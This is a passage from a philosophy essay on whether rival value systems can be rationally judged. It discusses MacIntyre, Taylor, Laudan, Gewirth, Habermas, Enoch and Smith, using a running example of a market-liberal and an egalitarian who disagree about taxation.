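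Davidson's argument therefore seriously weakens the more extreme versions of the case. If he is right, the holders of rival value systems do not live in different worlds, and they always have some common ground. But he attacks incommensurability in the sense used by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, of theories that cannot be translated into one another, whereas MacIntyre used the word for claims that have no common measure. A and B both speak English and understand each other. Two people can agree on the length and weight of every parcel and still have no rule for saying whether a long, light parcel is bigger than a short, heavy one. In the same way, A and B might agree on ninety-nine beliefs out of a hundred, including many moral ones, and find that the ninety-nine do not imply how much A owes to his hungry neighbour.

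However, lacking a shared criterion is a much smaller obstacle than lacking a shared world, and no general argument shows that the parties to a given dispute must lack one. A and B would have to look for it. Both believe that a title obtained by theft is void, so if they traced some of the disputed wealth to theft, they might agree to return it without first settling whose theory of justice is correct. For the rest of the money, they would need to find another shared belief, or one of them would have to find a fault in his own position.

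## The case that a value system can fail by its own standards

A person does not need a neutral judge to recognize a fault in his own position. MacIntyre built a theory of rational change on this point in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), the sequel to *After Virtue*. He still denied that anyone can compare rival ideas of justice from a neutral standpoint, because people learn from their own communities how to reason as well as what to value. But he thought that a body of beliefs can break down by the standards of the people who hold it, and that outsiders can sometimes explain the breakdown better than the holders can. The holders then have a reason to change their minds. The regress argument does not undermine this reason, because the losing side is judged by its own criterion.

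### How a tradition breaks down

MacIntyre's theory is about traditions, by which he means lines of inquiry and practice that continue over time and have their own standards of reasoning. A tradition begins in a particular community, whose members accept certain texts, authorities and customs without question. They begin to question these when two authoritative texts conflict, when the old rules do not cover a new situation, or when they meet outsiders who live differently. They respond by reinterpreting some beliefs and dropping others, while keeping enough to recognise the result as the same tradition. In time they can compare their beliefs with those of their predecessors and say where their predecessors went wrong. Lutz (2019) explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* that people learn how to reason from their tradition, and that those who solve its problems change how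 later members reason.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, reviewing MacIntyre's book in The New York Review of Books in December 1989, takes an example of such a repair from Aristotle. In Cyme, a city in Asia Minor, a man who prosecuted someone for murder won automatically if enough of his own relatives served as witnesses. Aristotle thought the law extremely stupid. Nussbaum suggests that the people of Cyme might have given it up themselves after noticing that it relied on bad evidence and fitted poorly with their other ideas about justice.

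Sometimes repairs to a value system stop working. Its members go on using the methods they trust, but they make no progress by their own standards and keep finding new contradictions that nothing in their stock of beliefs seems able to remove. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis. He introduced the idea in a 1977 essay with examples from private life, such as a man who believes that his employers value him highly until they suddenly fire him. The man needs to learn why he was fired and also how he could have misread the people around him so badly, because he can no longer trust his judgment of them.

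According to MacIntyre, the members of a tradition resolve a crisis if they meet three conditions.

1. They find a coherent solution to the problems that caused it.
2. They explain why the tradition could not solve those problems before.
3. They show that the new ideas continue the tradition's central beliefs, so that they have repaired it and not replaced it.

A rival tradition can solve the crisis and explain the earlier failure, but it cannot provide continuity, because it comes from outside. Members of the tradition in crisis first have to learn the rival's ideas from within, as one learns a language by living among its speakers. They may then find the rival's explanation of their failure convincing by the same standards that led them to admit it. If so, MacIntyre thinks, reason requires them to acknowledge that the rival is superior. Davson-Galle classed conversion as non-rational, but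 *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* describes this kind of conversion as a movement toward greater intelligibility. The convert can explain what was wrong with his old view in terms he accepted while he held it.

MacIntyre's conditions look much like the neutral standards he says do not exist. It seems that every inquirer has to prefer solved problems to unsolved ones and consistency to contradiction. Nussbaum observes that MacIntyre himself respects standards, such as logical consistency, that belong to no particular tradition. He can reply that the conditions have little content until a tradition fills them in, since physicists and theologians must both solve their problems but have different ideas of what a problem is. That is true, but he would still be granting that inquirers share some standards. He could grant this openly with little damage to his theory, which needs only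 the weaker claim that the shared standards cannot by themselves decide between A and B. That claim is true, since A and B might both be consistent.

### Galileo and the thrown stone

MacIntyre's favourite example is the end of late medieval physics. Its Aristotelian practitioners held that nothing keeps moving unless something keeps moving it. This explains why a cart stops when the horse stops pulling, but not why a stone flies on after it leaves the hand. Aristotle had suggested that the air pushes the stone along, and some medieval philosophers proposed that the thrower gives it an impetus, an inner force that carries it forward. During the Renaissance, philosophers at Padua were still looking for what kept the stone moving. Meanwhile, astronomers predicted the planets' positions with geometrical devices that did not fit Aristotle's physics, and some concluded that astronomy need not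 describe how the heavens really work.

Galileo argued that a body in steady motion carries on by itself, so physicists no longer had to explain what keeps a thrown stone moving, only what slows it down or bends its path. (Galileo thought this was true of motion in a circle, and later physicists thought it was true of motion in a straight line.) The new theory solved the problem and also explained why the long search for a cause of the stone's continued motion had failed, since no such cause existed. An Aristotelian could appreciate both achievements, because he too wanted a coherent account of motion.

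In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues from this case that we can compare rival theories by how well each accounts for the other, in addition to the usual comparison of each with the facts. Galileo's successors can make a convincing case that the move from Aristotle's physics to theirs was a gain in understanding, and nobody can make an equally convincing case for the reverse move. The claim is only that the new theory is better than the old one, and a still better one may replace it.

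Taylor's harder case is closer to the dispute between A and B, because the two sides disagree about what counts as success. Plato, Aristotle and their followers thought that understanding nature meant grasping a meaningful order and finding one's proper place in it. Galileo's heirs thought it meant knowing how things work, which brings the power to predict and control them. A modern scientist who points to the success of technology is therefore only showing that his science meets his own standard. Taylor grants that neither side could have won if they had debated on Mount Olympus, before either had any results.

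But the older view implied a limit on what its rival could achieve. Its holders thought that matter embodies the Forms, the ideal patterns of things, only roughly, so practical tinkerers might stumble on useful effects but should never find exact laws that hold everywhere. When the new scientists did find such laws and gained enormous power over nature from them, holders of the older view had to explain a success that their own assumptions ruled out, while the new scientists faced no comparable difficulty.

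This argument works because even an ancient philosopher recognised the ability to get things done as one kind of understanding, though a lowly one. Taylor admits that something like a criterion therefore still operates. He argues that two sides can share a criterion that one of them has given little weight, and that a rival's success can force that side to give it more. The victory is limited, however. Taylor mentions ecological critics, who regard modern technological civilisation as a spectacular failure at living in tune with the cosmos. Such critics can accept that Galileo's heirs learned far more about how things move and still doubt that they live better.

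Some changes of mind do not depend on comparing results. Taylor imagines a boy called Pete who screams at his parents, bullies the younger children and feels cheated all the time. Pete realizes that he had vaguely believed the family owed him more because he was the eldest. He would never have defended this principle if anyone had stated it, and he gives it up once he sees it clearly. Taylor thinks Pete can trust his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. People who join cults also say that their confusion has lifted, so that feeling alone doesn't show that a new view is right. Pete's case is persuasive because he can say exactly which belief he dropped and sees no reason to hold it.

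### Do moral traditions fail in the same way?

Peña (2019), in *Alasdair Agonistes*, objects that almost all of MacIntyre's examples of rational change come from natural science, although his real subject is ethics. New scientific theories tend to replace old ones, but new moral theories do not, so a professor at a modern university can still defend Aristotle's ethics but not his biology. Peña suspects that MacIntyre took a pattern of linear progress from science, where physical laws constrain inquiry, and applied it to ethics, where they do not.

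One of Taylor's moral examples is the public torture and execution of a parricide in the middle of the eighteenth century. In his view, people of that time thought pain mattered, but they also thought that a horrible crime upset an order running through both society and the cosmos, and that only a horrible punishment could restore it. When people stopped believing in such an order, this weightier consideration no longer overrode the reason they already had not to inflict pain. Taylor adds that the change had other causes, some possibly sinister.

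Taylor treats the subordination of women similarly. Once people could imagine women and men having equal status, opponents of equality could no longer ignore the idea. They had to say that equality would be right if women were not weaker or less gifted, or if the order of things did not require inequality. Such excuses can turn out to be false, and Taylor notes that people refuted the claims about ability by trying equality out.

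These are cases of moral progress by argument, and they partly answer Peña. But in both, the losing side relied on a belief about the cosmos or about human abilities that turned out to be wrong. A moral outlook that relies on no such belief would be much harder to dislodge, and A's conviction that he is entitled to what he earned may be one. Taylor admits that we hardly understand the place of human sacrifice in Aztec life, and he expects that reason will be unable to decide some conflicts between cultures. He only denies that anyone can know this before trying.

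MacIntyre later looked for evidence in biographies. Lutz describes MacIntyre's use of the Russian writer Vasily Grossman, who began as a compliant author of Soviet fiction and became a witness against Soviet tyranny. Grossman's commitment to justice and truthfulness led him to condemn a state that claimed to be building a just society. Yet MacIntyre points out that many others with apparently the same education and moral formation never developed the same judgment. One member of a tradition may therefore see a crisis that most others do not.

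### The missing step from Aristotle to Augustine

The most important moral case in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* is the work of Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. Aquinas inherited the Christian thought of Augustine, who held that the human will is disobedient by nature and that reason needs faith to answer the central questions of life. He also studied Aristotle, who had developed a detailed account of the human good without any such doctrine. MacIntyre argues that Aquinas combined the two in a scheme that was rationally superior to its rivals because it could answer objections that neither could answer alone.

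Nussbaum accepts that MacIntyre gives reasons for preferring Augustine supplemented by Aristotle to Augustine alone, but she finds no reason for a follower of Aristotle to accept Augustine. Aristotle thought that human beings incline by nature towards virtue, and that most people can live well if they have education, material support and the will to make an effort. To someone who believes this, she says, the doctrine of original sin would seem crazy. When she tries to reconstruct MacIntyre's argument, she finds it circular. He favours the Catholic Church partly because it has the authority to secure agreement, and he thinks people need such authority because of original sin. He then supports the doctrine of original sin by calling our inability to live by morality the central human experience.

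To meet his own conditions, MacIntyre needed a problem that Aristotle's followers recognised as theirs and could not solve. One candidate is that people who know what is best often do something else. Aristotle found this puzzling, and he had no concept quite like the Christian idea of the will. A defender of Augustine could say that a disordered will explains such behaviour. But an Aristotelian can also explain it by strong appetites and bad habits, and even someone who adopts the concept of a will need not conclude that everyone's will is corrupt from birth. Nussbaum is right that MacIntyre has not justified his conclusion about Aquinas. However, her criticism does not undermine his general account, because she shows that he failed to do what that account requires.

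She also disputes his view that people can argue productively about the good life only within a settled framework of agreement. Aristotle said his contemporaries agreed on the name of the goal, *eudaimonia* or the good human life, and on nothing else. He began instead from experiences that everyone has. Everyone knows they will die and at some time fears it, so people everywhere can ask what it means to face that fear well, and courage is the name for doing so. Everyone also has bodily appetites that are sometimes hard to control, and moderation is the name for handling them well. People in different societies will give different answers, but they will know they are answering the same question. Nussbaum calls this only a starting point. For example, A and B both know what it is to fear being old, ill and short of money, but they still disagree about who should pay.

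### Laudan on criticising an aim

In *Science and Values* (1986; first published in 1984), the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan described a more gradual kind of change, in which people revise their aims one at a time. In his model, theories, methods and aims form a network, and each can give scientists a reason to revise the others. When doctors discovered that patients often improve after taking a sugar pill, for instance, they had a reason to change their methods and compare drugs with dummy treatments. On the view Laudan opposed, scientists use their methods to settle disputes about facts and their aims to settle disputes about methods, but have no way to settle disputes about aims.

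Laudan gave two grounds for criticising an aim. One is that nobody can achieve it, or could tell whether they had. Scientists once hoped for infallible knowledge, and they had good reason to settle for less when they learned how often well-supported theories turn out false. The other is that the aim conflicts with what its holders do and approve of. Many eighteenth-century scientists said that science should avoid speculating about things nobody can observe, yet some of their most successful theories explained electricity and heat by invisible fluids. Scientists eventually changed the official aim to fit the practice.

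Critics have argued that both grounds are weaker than they look. Cíntora, in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, objects that a ban on unattainable aims would rule out ideals, and that Laudan does not distinguish the impossible from the merely difficult. A judge will never be perfectly impartial, for example, but may be a better judge for trying. *Epistemic Values in Science* accepts the ban as sound but narrow, and suggests that Laudan's coherence test may justify changes of aim only after they have happened.

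Both criticisms matter for A and B. A wants every holding to have a clean title, but the records do not exist for most land, so nobody could tell whether a society had achieved this. B wants children to have equal chances, but Rawls himself acknowledged that a society with families can achieve this only imperfectly. If Laudan's rule meant giving up both aims, it would be too strict. A and B can reasonably keep them as ideals, but each then has to say how far short of the ideal a society may fall and still be just.

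Conflicts between aims and practice raise a different difficulty. Suppose A opposes taxing some people for the benefit of others but looks forward to a state pension worth far more than he paid in, while B campaigns for equal schooling but hires a private tutor for his daughter. Each has to change something, but Laudan's test does not settle whether it should be the aim or the behaviour. In the scientific case, the invisible fluids deserved some respect because the theories that used them worked so well. But B's hiring a tutor may show that equal schooling is too much to expect of parents, or only that B is weak, since failing to live up to an aim does not make the aim mistaken.

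### What a crisis would look like for A and B

Market-liberals face some problems by their own standards. Smoke from a factory drifts onto the neighbours' land without their consent. If property rights forbid all such smoke, hardly any industry is possible. If they allow some, someone must decide how much the neighbours have to tolerate. Firms can freely agree to merge or fix prices until customers have no alternative. Rich owners can use money they made in the market to buy subsidies and protection from competitors. Each of these problems threatens secure property or free exchange, so market-liberals can be troubled by it without caring about equality.

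Egalitarians also face objections based on their own standards. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, himself an egalitarian, asked why talented people who sincerely accept Rawls's difference principle should need high pay before they will use their talents to benefit the poor. If they do need it, the inequality seems to result from attitudes that the principle condemns. Limiting economic inequality also requires officials with power over other people's incomes, which is itself a form of inequality. And a policy that distributes goods more equally may leave fewer goods to meet anyone's needs.

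These problems would become a crisis for market-liberals if attempts to solve them kept making things worse by market-liberal standards. Suppose they tried to keep markets free by breaking up monopolies, but this required giving officials ever more discretion, and the largest firms learned to control how officials used it. An egalitarian could explain this by arguing that great inequalities of wealth turn into inequalities of power, which the powerful use to close the market to others. A market-liberal who found this convincing would have reason to limit inequality for the sake of free exchange. But he has his own explanation, that firms can buy favours only because the state has the power to grant them. To choose between the two explanations, he would need evidence about how politics works, which A and B could examine together.

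For egalitarians, the history of central planning comes close to MacIntyre's pattern. Many socialists hoped that planners would direct production towards need, but planned economies suffered persistent shortages and so failed by that standard. The market-liberal economist Friedrich Hayek explained that no planner can collect all the scattered knowledge of local wants and costs that market prices convey. Many egalitarians accepted this explanation without sharing Hayek's values. They left most production to markets and relied on taxes and public services to meet needs. In MacIntyre's terms, they repaired their tradition by borrowing from a rival. The shortages were strong evidence against planning as a method, but much weaker evidence against need as a criterion.

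Peña gives a less flattering account of such changes. Before 1991, he says, perhaps half the staff in humanities and social science departments were Marxists of some kind, and few are left today. He attributes this to political collapse rather than an epistemological crisis, and adds that the former Marxists did not all adopt the same new scheme. He is probably right that some of them simply left a losing side. But the collapse of a state run on Marxist lines was also evidence about Marxist ideas, so both explanations could be true.

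Nothing compels the members of a tradition to admit that they are in crisis, either. The Great Depression of the 1930s looked to many people like a failure of free markets, but the market-liberal economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that the American central bank had made it so severe by letting the money supply collapse. They had evidence for this explanation, but someone could give the same kind of answer to every slump, which would make his system strongly self-validating. Taylor says of pre-modern science that "beyond a certain point" its defenders could no longer pretend, but neither he nor MacIntyre can say in general where that point lies.

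It is also unclear which tradition would be in crisis. Peña compares dividing intellectual history into traditions to sorting animals into species. The history is continuous, and where to draw the lines is partly a matter of convention. MacIntyre treats liberalism as a single tradition that includes both A and B. On that view, their endless quarrel over taxes is one tradition's failure to solve its own problem, whereas others would see two traditions that are doing fairly well. The boundaries also determine whether egalitarians who accept markets have repaired their tradition or left it. But people can ask whether a new belief solves an old problem, and whether it explains the earlier failure, without settling where the boundaries are. MacIntyre's account is therefore more useful to A and B if they apply it to particular beliefs rather than to whole traditions.

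Even then, the most serious limitation is that A's system and B's might each go on solving its own problems for centuries, and without a crisis there would be no way to judge between them. Trenery (2014), in *Alasdair MacIntyre, George Lindbeck and the Nature of Tradition*, describes superiority on this account as a retrospective measure. A tradition's record can show that the tradition is unjustified, or that it is justified so far. Trenery thinks this is enough to answer relativism, and it may be, but it does not help A and B decide how to vote this year.

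MacIntyre would deny that both systems are healthy, because he thinks human beings have an end by nature and that both sides have forgotten it. In his 2008 reply to critics, he admits that *After Virtue* explained this badly. He had tried to keep his metaphysical commitments to a minimum, so he described the human end without the account of human nature that it needed. He says he should have argued that modern moral disputes have their peculiar character because people have lost the concept of an end that a living thing reaches when it develops as its nature requires. He uses this concept to judge an economy by whether it lets people deliberate together and achieve common goods. He suggests that a successful investor with a taste for luxuries may be worse off, as a human being, than the people who suffer for that success.

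If MacIntyre is right about human ends, A's system and B's could both flourish by their own criteria and still be mistaken. But A and B can reject his account of human ends as easily as they reject each other's accounts of justice. To persuade them by his own method, he would have to start from something that already troubles them. A might admit that he works such long hours for his family's house that he hardly sees his family. B might admit that the welfare programmes he votes for give poor people an income but no say in running their neighbourhood.

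## The case that every reasoner is committed to common standards

MacIntyre's method cannot settle the dispute between A and B if both are content with their own positions. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a commitment that people have simply because they act, argue or think about what to do. Anyone who rejected such a commitment would contradict himself, so the judge in the regress argument could use it as a criterion without begging the question against anyone.

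### Gewirth's argument from action

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the University of Chicago philosopher Alan Gewirth made the most ambitious attempt to show that every reasoner is committed to common standards. He begins with a person who acts for some purpose, good or bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example of a burglar, who would not break into a house unless he thought it worth doing. Anyone who acts can then reason in six steps.

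1. I do X for some purpose E.
2. E is good, at least in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
3. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I cannot expect to achieve E, or any other purpose, without them.
4. I must therefore have both of them.
5. I have a right to each, so other people ought at least not to take them from me or get in their way.
6. I have these rights because I am an agent with purposes, so every other agent with purposes has them too.

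Freedom here means controlling one's own behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Basic well-being consists of life, health and the things that sustain them, such as food and shelter. Gewirth adds whatever prevents a person's ability to act from shrinking, such as safety from theft and broken promises, and whatever expands that ability, such as education, income and self-esteem. He calls the rights to freedom and well-being "generic rights". His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, is that everyone must respect the generic rights of the people their actions affect as much as their own.

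Gewirth claims that every consistent agent must believe that all agents have moral rights. He does not claim to deduce these rights from facts about what people need. His claim would be enough for A and B, since each would have to accept the principle from his own point of view.

Someone might try to stop at step 5 by saying that he has rights because of some special merit, such as hard work. Gewirth replies that this person would then have to accept that he would have no rights if he lacked the merit. But by step 5 every agent has to claim the rights, whether or not he has the merit. The only ground left for the claim is being an agent with purposes, which idle people are as much as hard-working ones. If this is right, A has some rights that he did not earn, and so does a neighbour who has earned nothing. A could still claim further rights to what he did earn.

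### From needing something to having a right to it

The weakest step is from 4 to 5, because people can need things badly without having a right to them. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, defends the step by contradiction. Suppose I deny that I have rights to freedom and well-being. I must then deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. In that case other people are permitted to take them, so it is permissible for me to be without them. But I have already accepted that I must have them.

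The philosopher Martin Golding objected that there is no contradiction here. In his view, "I must have freedom" states what I need, while "others may take it" gives them moral permission. Gewirth answered that both statements rest on the same standard, the agent's own requirements for acting. The right in step 5 is therefore only prudential, meaning it rests on the agent's own interests. It becomes moral at step 6, when the agent extends it to everyone.

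This answer preserves the contradiction only by weakening the claimed right. Imagine two castaways, one of whom has found two flasks of water. The other must drink to live. From the standpoint of his own needs, he cannot accept that the finder may keep both. But if his "right" means only this, the finder can agree that, from the thirsty man's standpoint, those needs count against the finder keeping both flasks, and still go on drinking. If the right is supposed to give the finder a reason to share, the thirsty man's need does not establish it without a further premise, such as that everyone's needs matter. Most people would accept that premise, but an egoist would not, and Gewirth set out to convince the egoist too.

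Gewirth points out that slaves have claimed a right to freedom even though their masters had never agreed to any such rule. This shows that a claim to a right need not rest on an agreement. But the slaves presumably meant that their masters were doing wrong, not only that slavery was bad for the slaves.

Gewirth also considers an amoralist, who refuses to use words like "ought" and "right" and so neither asserts nor denies that he has rights. Suppose something threatens his life and he can save himself only by doing X. Gewirth argues that he must think "I ought to do X", and therefore "I ought to be free to do X", and therefore "other people ought not to stop me". The first thought is hard to avoid for anyone who wants to live, but the last does not follow from it. A chess player may conclude that she ought to attack on the left, and she needs her opponent not to block the attack, but she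 doesn't think he ought to allow it.

Gewirth still has defenders. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) argues that a prudent person has to identify with the role of an agent in general, and that this gives him reason to recognise everyone's rights. If he saw himself that way, step 6 would be easy. But the egoist sees himself as one particular agent, and prudence does not obviously require him to see himself otherwise. White, who wants to revive Gewirth's argument, notes in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* that it attracted a great deal of attention between 1978 and 2000 and very little since.

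Gewirth probably failed to refute the amoralist, but A and B are not amoralists. Each already believes that other people would wrong him if they robbed him or locked him up, so each grants something like step 5. At step 6, it is then fair to ask each of them why he would have a moral right to the conditions he needs in order to act if his neighbour does not.

### What arguing commits people to

Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher, looked for common standards in argument instead of action. In an essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), he accepts that nobody can prove a first principle by deriving it from other statements, because those statements would need proof too. But he thinks one can justify a principle by showing that nobody can dispute it without relying on it.

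"I hereby assert that I do not exist" is what Apel calls a pragmatic self-contradiction. The sentence contains no logical contradiction, but asserting it requires a speaker who exists. In *Argumentative Discourse*, Kettner (2017) gives an example closer to ethics. Suppose someone claims that people may assert whatever serves their interests. If he is right, his listeners cannot treat his own claim as a serious attempt to convince them of something true.

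Apel thinks a person also contradicts himself if he asserts, as true, that he need not recognise the equal rights of everyone who could join the argument. This is less obvious, because a slave owner could write a treatise for other slave owners arguing that slaves have no right to a hearing, and his readers would understand it. Apel answers that anyone who claims a view is true also claims that it could survive objections from anybody. The slave owner cannot know that his view would survive the slaves' objections if he refuses to hear them. That gives him a reason to listen to them, at least if he cares whether he is right, but not yet a reason to free them.

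Apel's colleague Jürgen Habermas, in *Communicative Ethics* (1998), lists four things that people take for granted when they try to convince one another:

- Nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be shut out.
- Everyone has an equal chance to contribute.
- The participants mean what they say.
- Nobody is under coercion, so that only the better reasons decide who says yes or no.

Real arguments often fall short of this. But if a speaker learns that his opponent agreed only out of fear, he can no longer claim to have convinced him.

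Habermas combines these rules with the idea that justifying a norm means showing that everyone concerned could accept it in a discussion of this kind. From the two he hopes to reach a principle of universalisation (U), which holds that a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects that general observance of it would have for each person's interests and values. Rawls's veil of ignorance lets one philosopher work out alone what everybody would choose, but Habermas wants the people concerned to have the discussion themselves, because they may describe their interests differently than a philosopher would. In practice they can never all take part, since many norms affect people not yet born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports the objection that once some participants have to imagine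 what others would say, the discussion differs little from reasoning alone.

Habermas at first hoped to derive (U) logically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone, even among his followers, thinks the derivation works, and he gradually retreated from it. He later offered (U) as a hypothesis and supported it with a theory of how modern societies develop. Critics such as Amy Allen object that this theory treats European modernity as the more advanced stage. Seyla Benhabib argued that (U) is redundant and would keep only the simpler idea that a valid norm is one everyone concerned could accept in such a discussion. She would support this idea with openly moral premises about respect for everyone and equal reciprocity. But anyone who rejects those premises can then reject the simpler idea without self-contradiction.

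#### Do the rules bind anyone outside the argument?

Suppose a landlord and his tenant debate rent control at a public meeting. The landlord listens, answers honestly and gives the tenant equal time to speak. The next morning he evicts the tenant for late payment. He may have done something wrong, but he has not contradicted anything he took for granted in the debate.

Habermas agrees with this much. He says that the rules of argument create duties within argument, but that these are not moral duties and do not directly govern how people treat one another elsewhere. Moral obligations come only from the norms that people justify by arguing. If the landlord and tenant had found a rule about evictions that everyone concerned could accept, that rule would bind the landlord in the morning.

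Apel goes further, arguing that anyone who seriously asks whether ethics binds him is already looking for a justified answer, and that open argument is the only way to get one. Parties with rival claims about what is right must therefore settle their conflict by argument if they want a rational settlement. The landlord may not want one, since he already has the law on his side. Apel also admits that responsible people cannot always act as if everyone else followed the rules. Two politicians negotiating disarmament may both sincerely accept them, but neither can be certain that the other does.

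Kettner, who defends much of Apel's position, concludes that the morality built into argument is too thin to compare with ordinary morality. People can extend its spirit to the rest of their lives, but he describes this as one moral outlook among others. This seems right, because arguing in good faith rules out deceiving or threatening the people one is trying to convince but does not determine how much to pay them or whether to help them when they are ill.

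### Enoch's shmagent

David Enoch raised a more general objection in *Agency, shmagency* (2006). His target is constitutivism, the view that the norms everyone must follow come from what it is to be an agent. Christine Korsgaard, for example, holds that agents constitute themselves by acting, and that they must follow certain principles to do so. Enoch compares agency with chess. The rules of chess determine how a bishop may move, but they give no one a reason to play. Likewise, someone could accept that agents necessarily have a certain aim and reply, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks that aim. Constitutivists would need to give this person a reason to be an agent, and they could not find one in the nature of agency.

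The main reply is that nobody can stand outside agency as one can stand outside chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points to two differences. Playing any game, including chess, is already a way of being an agent. And a person who asks whether to go on being an agent is weighing reasons for action, which is what agents do. People stop being agents when they fall asleep or die, and they can do so on purpose, but deciding to is itself an exercise of agency. A shmagent who demands a reason is therefore already engaged in the activity he claims not to care about.

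Enoch can answer that an activity may be unavoidable without giving anyone a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess may not care whether he wins. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that inescapability alone creates authority, but some constitutivists don't rely on inescapability. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that the authority of agency's basic norm does not depend on agency validating itself.

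For rival value systems, it matters more which norms follow from the idea of agency. Ferrero defends only the claim that agency is inescapable and leaves open whether substantive norms follow from it. A and B are both agents, and neither wants to be a shmagent. But if agency requires only that they take suitable means to their ends and avoid contradicting themselves, they can both do so perfectly and still disagree about the tax.

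### Would fully informed people agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith tried to connect morality with rationality in another way. He holds that a person has reason to do what he would want himself to do if he were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and has made his desires as coherent and unified as possible. Smith claims that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, whatever desires they started with. He accepts that if they would not, there are no reasons of the kind that moral judgments presuppose. Street holds the opposite view, that coherent people could value anything, even what her Caligula values.

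Derek Parfit made a similar prediction in *On What Matters* (2011), though he did not think that agreement makes a moral belief true. He thought that if people knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences, they would have similar beliefs about what matters. If they would still disagree deeply, he thought, it would be hard to believe that anyone can recognise moral truths. Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on a similar hope in 2004 when he proposed aligning a powerful AI with what humanity would want if people knew more.

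Smith's evidence is mostly historical. Arguments have helped change people's minds about slavery and the status of women, and many remaining disputes involve people who defer to an authority instead of reasoning freely. Parfit's evidence comes from moral theory. He compared the defenders of three moral theories to people climbing one mountain from different sides. He argued that the best versions of Kant's ethics, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism (which tests principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them) and rule consequentialism (which favours the rules with the best results) all support the same principles.

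Neither kind of evidence is very strong. Wars and laws also spread the rejection of slavery, and a shared culture can make people agree whether or not they are right. Parfit had to revise his three theories, which did not include Nozick's theory of rights, to make them agree, and some of their defenders prefer the originals. Better evidence would come from groups that began with very different values, had little power over one another, and moved towards the same conclusions as they learned more.

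Refuting the claim of convergence would take two people who met all the conditions and still disagreed, and nobody meets all the conditions. Rawls and Nozick came closer than most, since they were colleagues for decades and knew each other's arguments well. Their disagreement counts somewhat against convergence, but they did not know everything about how taxes affect the poor, and either may have been biased in ways he could not see.

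A defender could always explain away such disagreements by saying that one side must have made a mistake. If the only sign of the mistake is the disagreement itself, the claim of convergence becomes strongly self-validating, because no disagreement could count against it. To avoid this, the defender has to say in advance what counts as ignorance or distortion, without mentioning the conclusions people reach. An opponent who offers Caligula as a counterexample likewise has to show that an ideally rational Caligula is possible, not just describe one.

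In papers from 2013 onwards, Smith tried to prove part of his claim by arguing that an ideal agent would want not to interfere with anyone's capacity to think and act, and to help people have that capacity. He starts from the fact that agents depend on their own capacities over time. When I plan a journey, for instance, I rely on my later self to remember the plan and carry it out. It is easy to see why I should protect my own future capacities but, as with Gewirth's argument, much harder to see why consistency alone requires me to protect a stranger's.

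### What these arguments would settle between A and B

Even if Gewirth's argument worked, A and B would still have to agree on which rights it supports. Legal scholar Roger Pilon's entry in the Encyclopedia of Ethics, *Gewirth, Alan* (1992), reports that Gewirth changed his answer. In an earlier version, agents claim a right to act voluntarily and for their own purposes, which leads to rights against coercion and harm. In later versions, they claim a right to the goods that successful action requires, so other people must sometimes help them. A could welcome the earlier version and B the later one. Pilon used Gewirth's method in a doctoral thesis defending limited government, while Gewirth went on to defend the welfare state.

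The later version fits the six steps better. According to step 4, I must have well-being, and I lack it whether a thief took my food or I never had any. A can reply that taxes reduce taxpayers' freedom and well-being. In response, Gewirth ranks rights by how necessary the things they protect are for action. On this ranking, a passer-by should ruin his clothes to save a drowning child, and a state may tax the wealthy to pay for poor people's basic health care and their children's schooling. The ranking also protects some of what A fears losing, since his house is his shelter and his parents need their medical care.

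In *The Community of Rights* (1996), Gewirth argued that the state should guarantee employment and that workers should own and control their firms. A would strongly object to this, but he might like other parts of the book. Gewirth said that people must support themselves if they can, and he thought permanent dependence on welfare was itself a moral problem. He also admitted that there might be rational arguments for quite different economic arrangements, because the case for workers' ownership depends partly on facts about motivation and productivity.

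So Gewirth's principle would support taxes for basic needs against a market-liberal who rejects all such taxes. Beyond basic needs, the principle is vague, because income and education expand a person's ability to act and there is no obvious point at which he has enough of them. It does not clearly favour a top tax rate of 30 per cent or 50 per cent, for example.

Market-liberals have also drawn conclusions from the rules of argument. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a former student of Habermas, argued that anyone who argues presupposes exclusive control of his own body, and that private property follows from this. The first claim is plausible while the argument lasts, but a speaker can control his own voice without owning land or a shop. An egalitarian could similarly argue that nobody speaks freely in front of an employer who can dismiss him, so free discussion requires economic security.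 Both are claims about what protects free discussion, and A and B could test them by looking at how people behave in meetings and elections.

Discourse ethics would determine who takes part in the discussion and how, so A could not shut out people who pay no tax, and B could not silence the rich. Its rules don't guarantee a tax rate that everyone can accept. If A sincerely rejected every top rate above 30 per cent and B every rate below 50, no rate would satisfy (U), and neither would keeping the present rate. Habermas allows for compromise where people find no common interest, so A and B might settle on 40 per cent without either showing that it was just.

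Convergence would decide the matter only if someone knew where ideal reasoners would end up. A expects them to respect his title to what he earned, and B expects them to see how much of it was luck. Neither can use what ideal reasoners would agree on as evidence, though both would have a reason to get their facts right and hear each other out. Ideal reasoners might also side with neither, agreeing that earning and need both create genuine claims but that the two cannot be weighed exactly against each other. Parfit himself thought that many comparisons of value are imprecise. Ideal reasoners could then share all their values and still find nothing that made 50 per cent more just than 40.

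## The case that rival systems each recognise real goods that cannot be ranked

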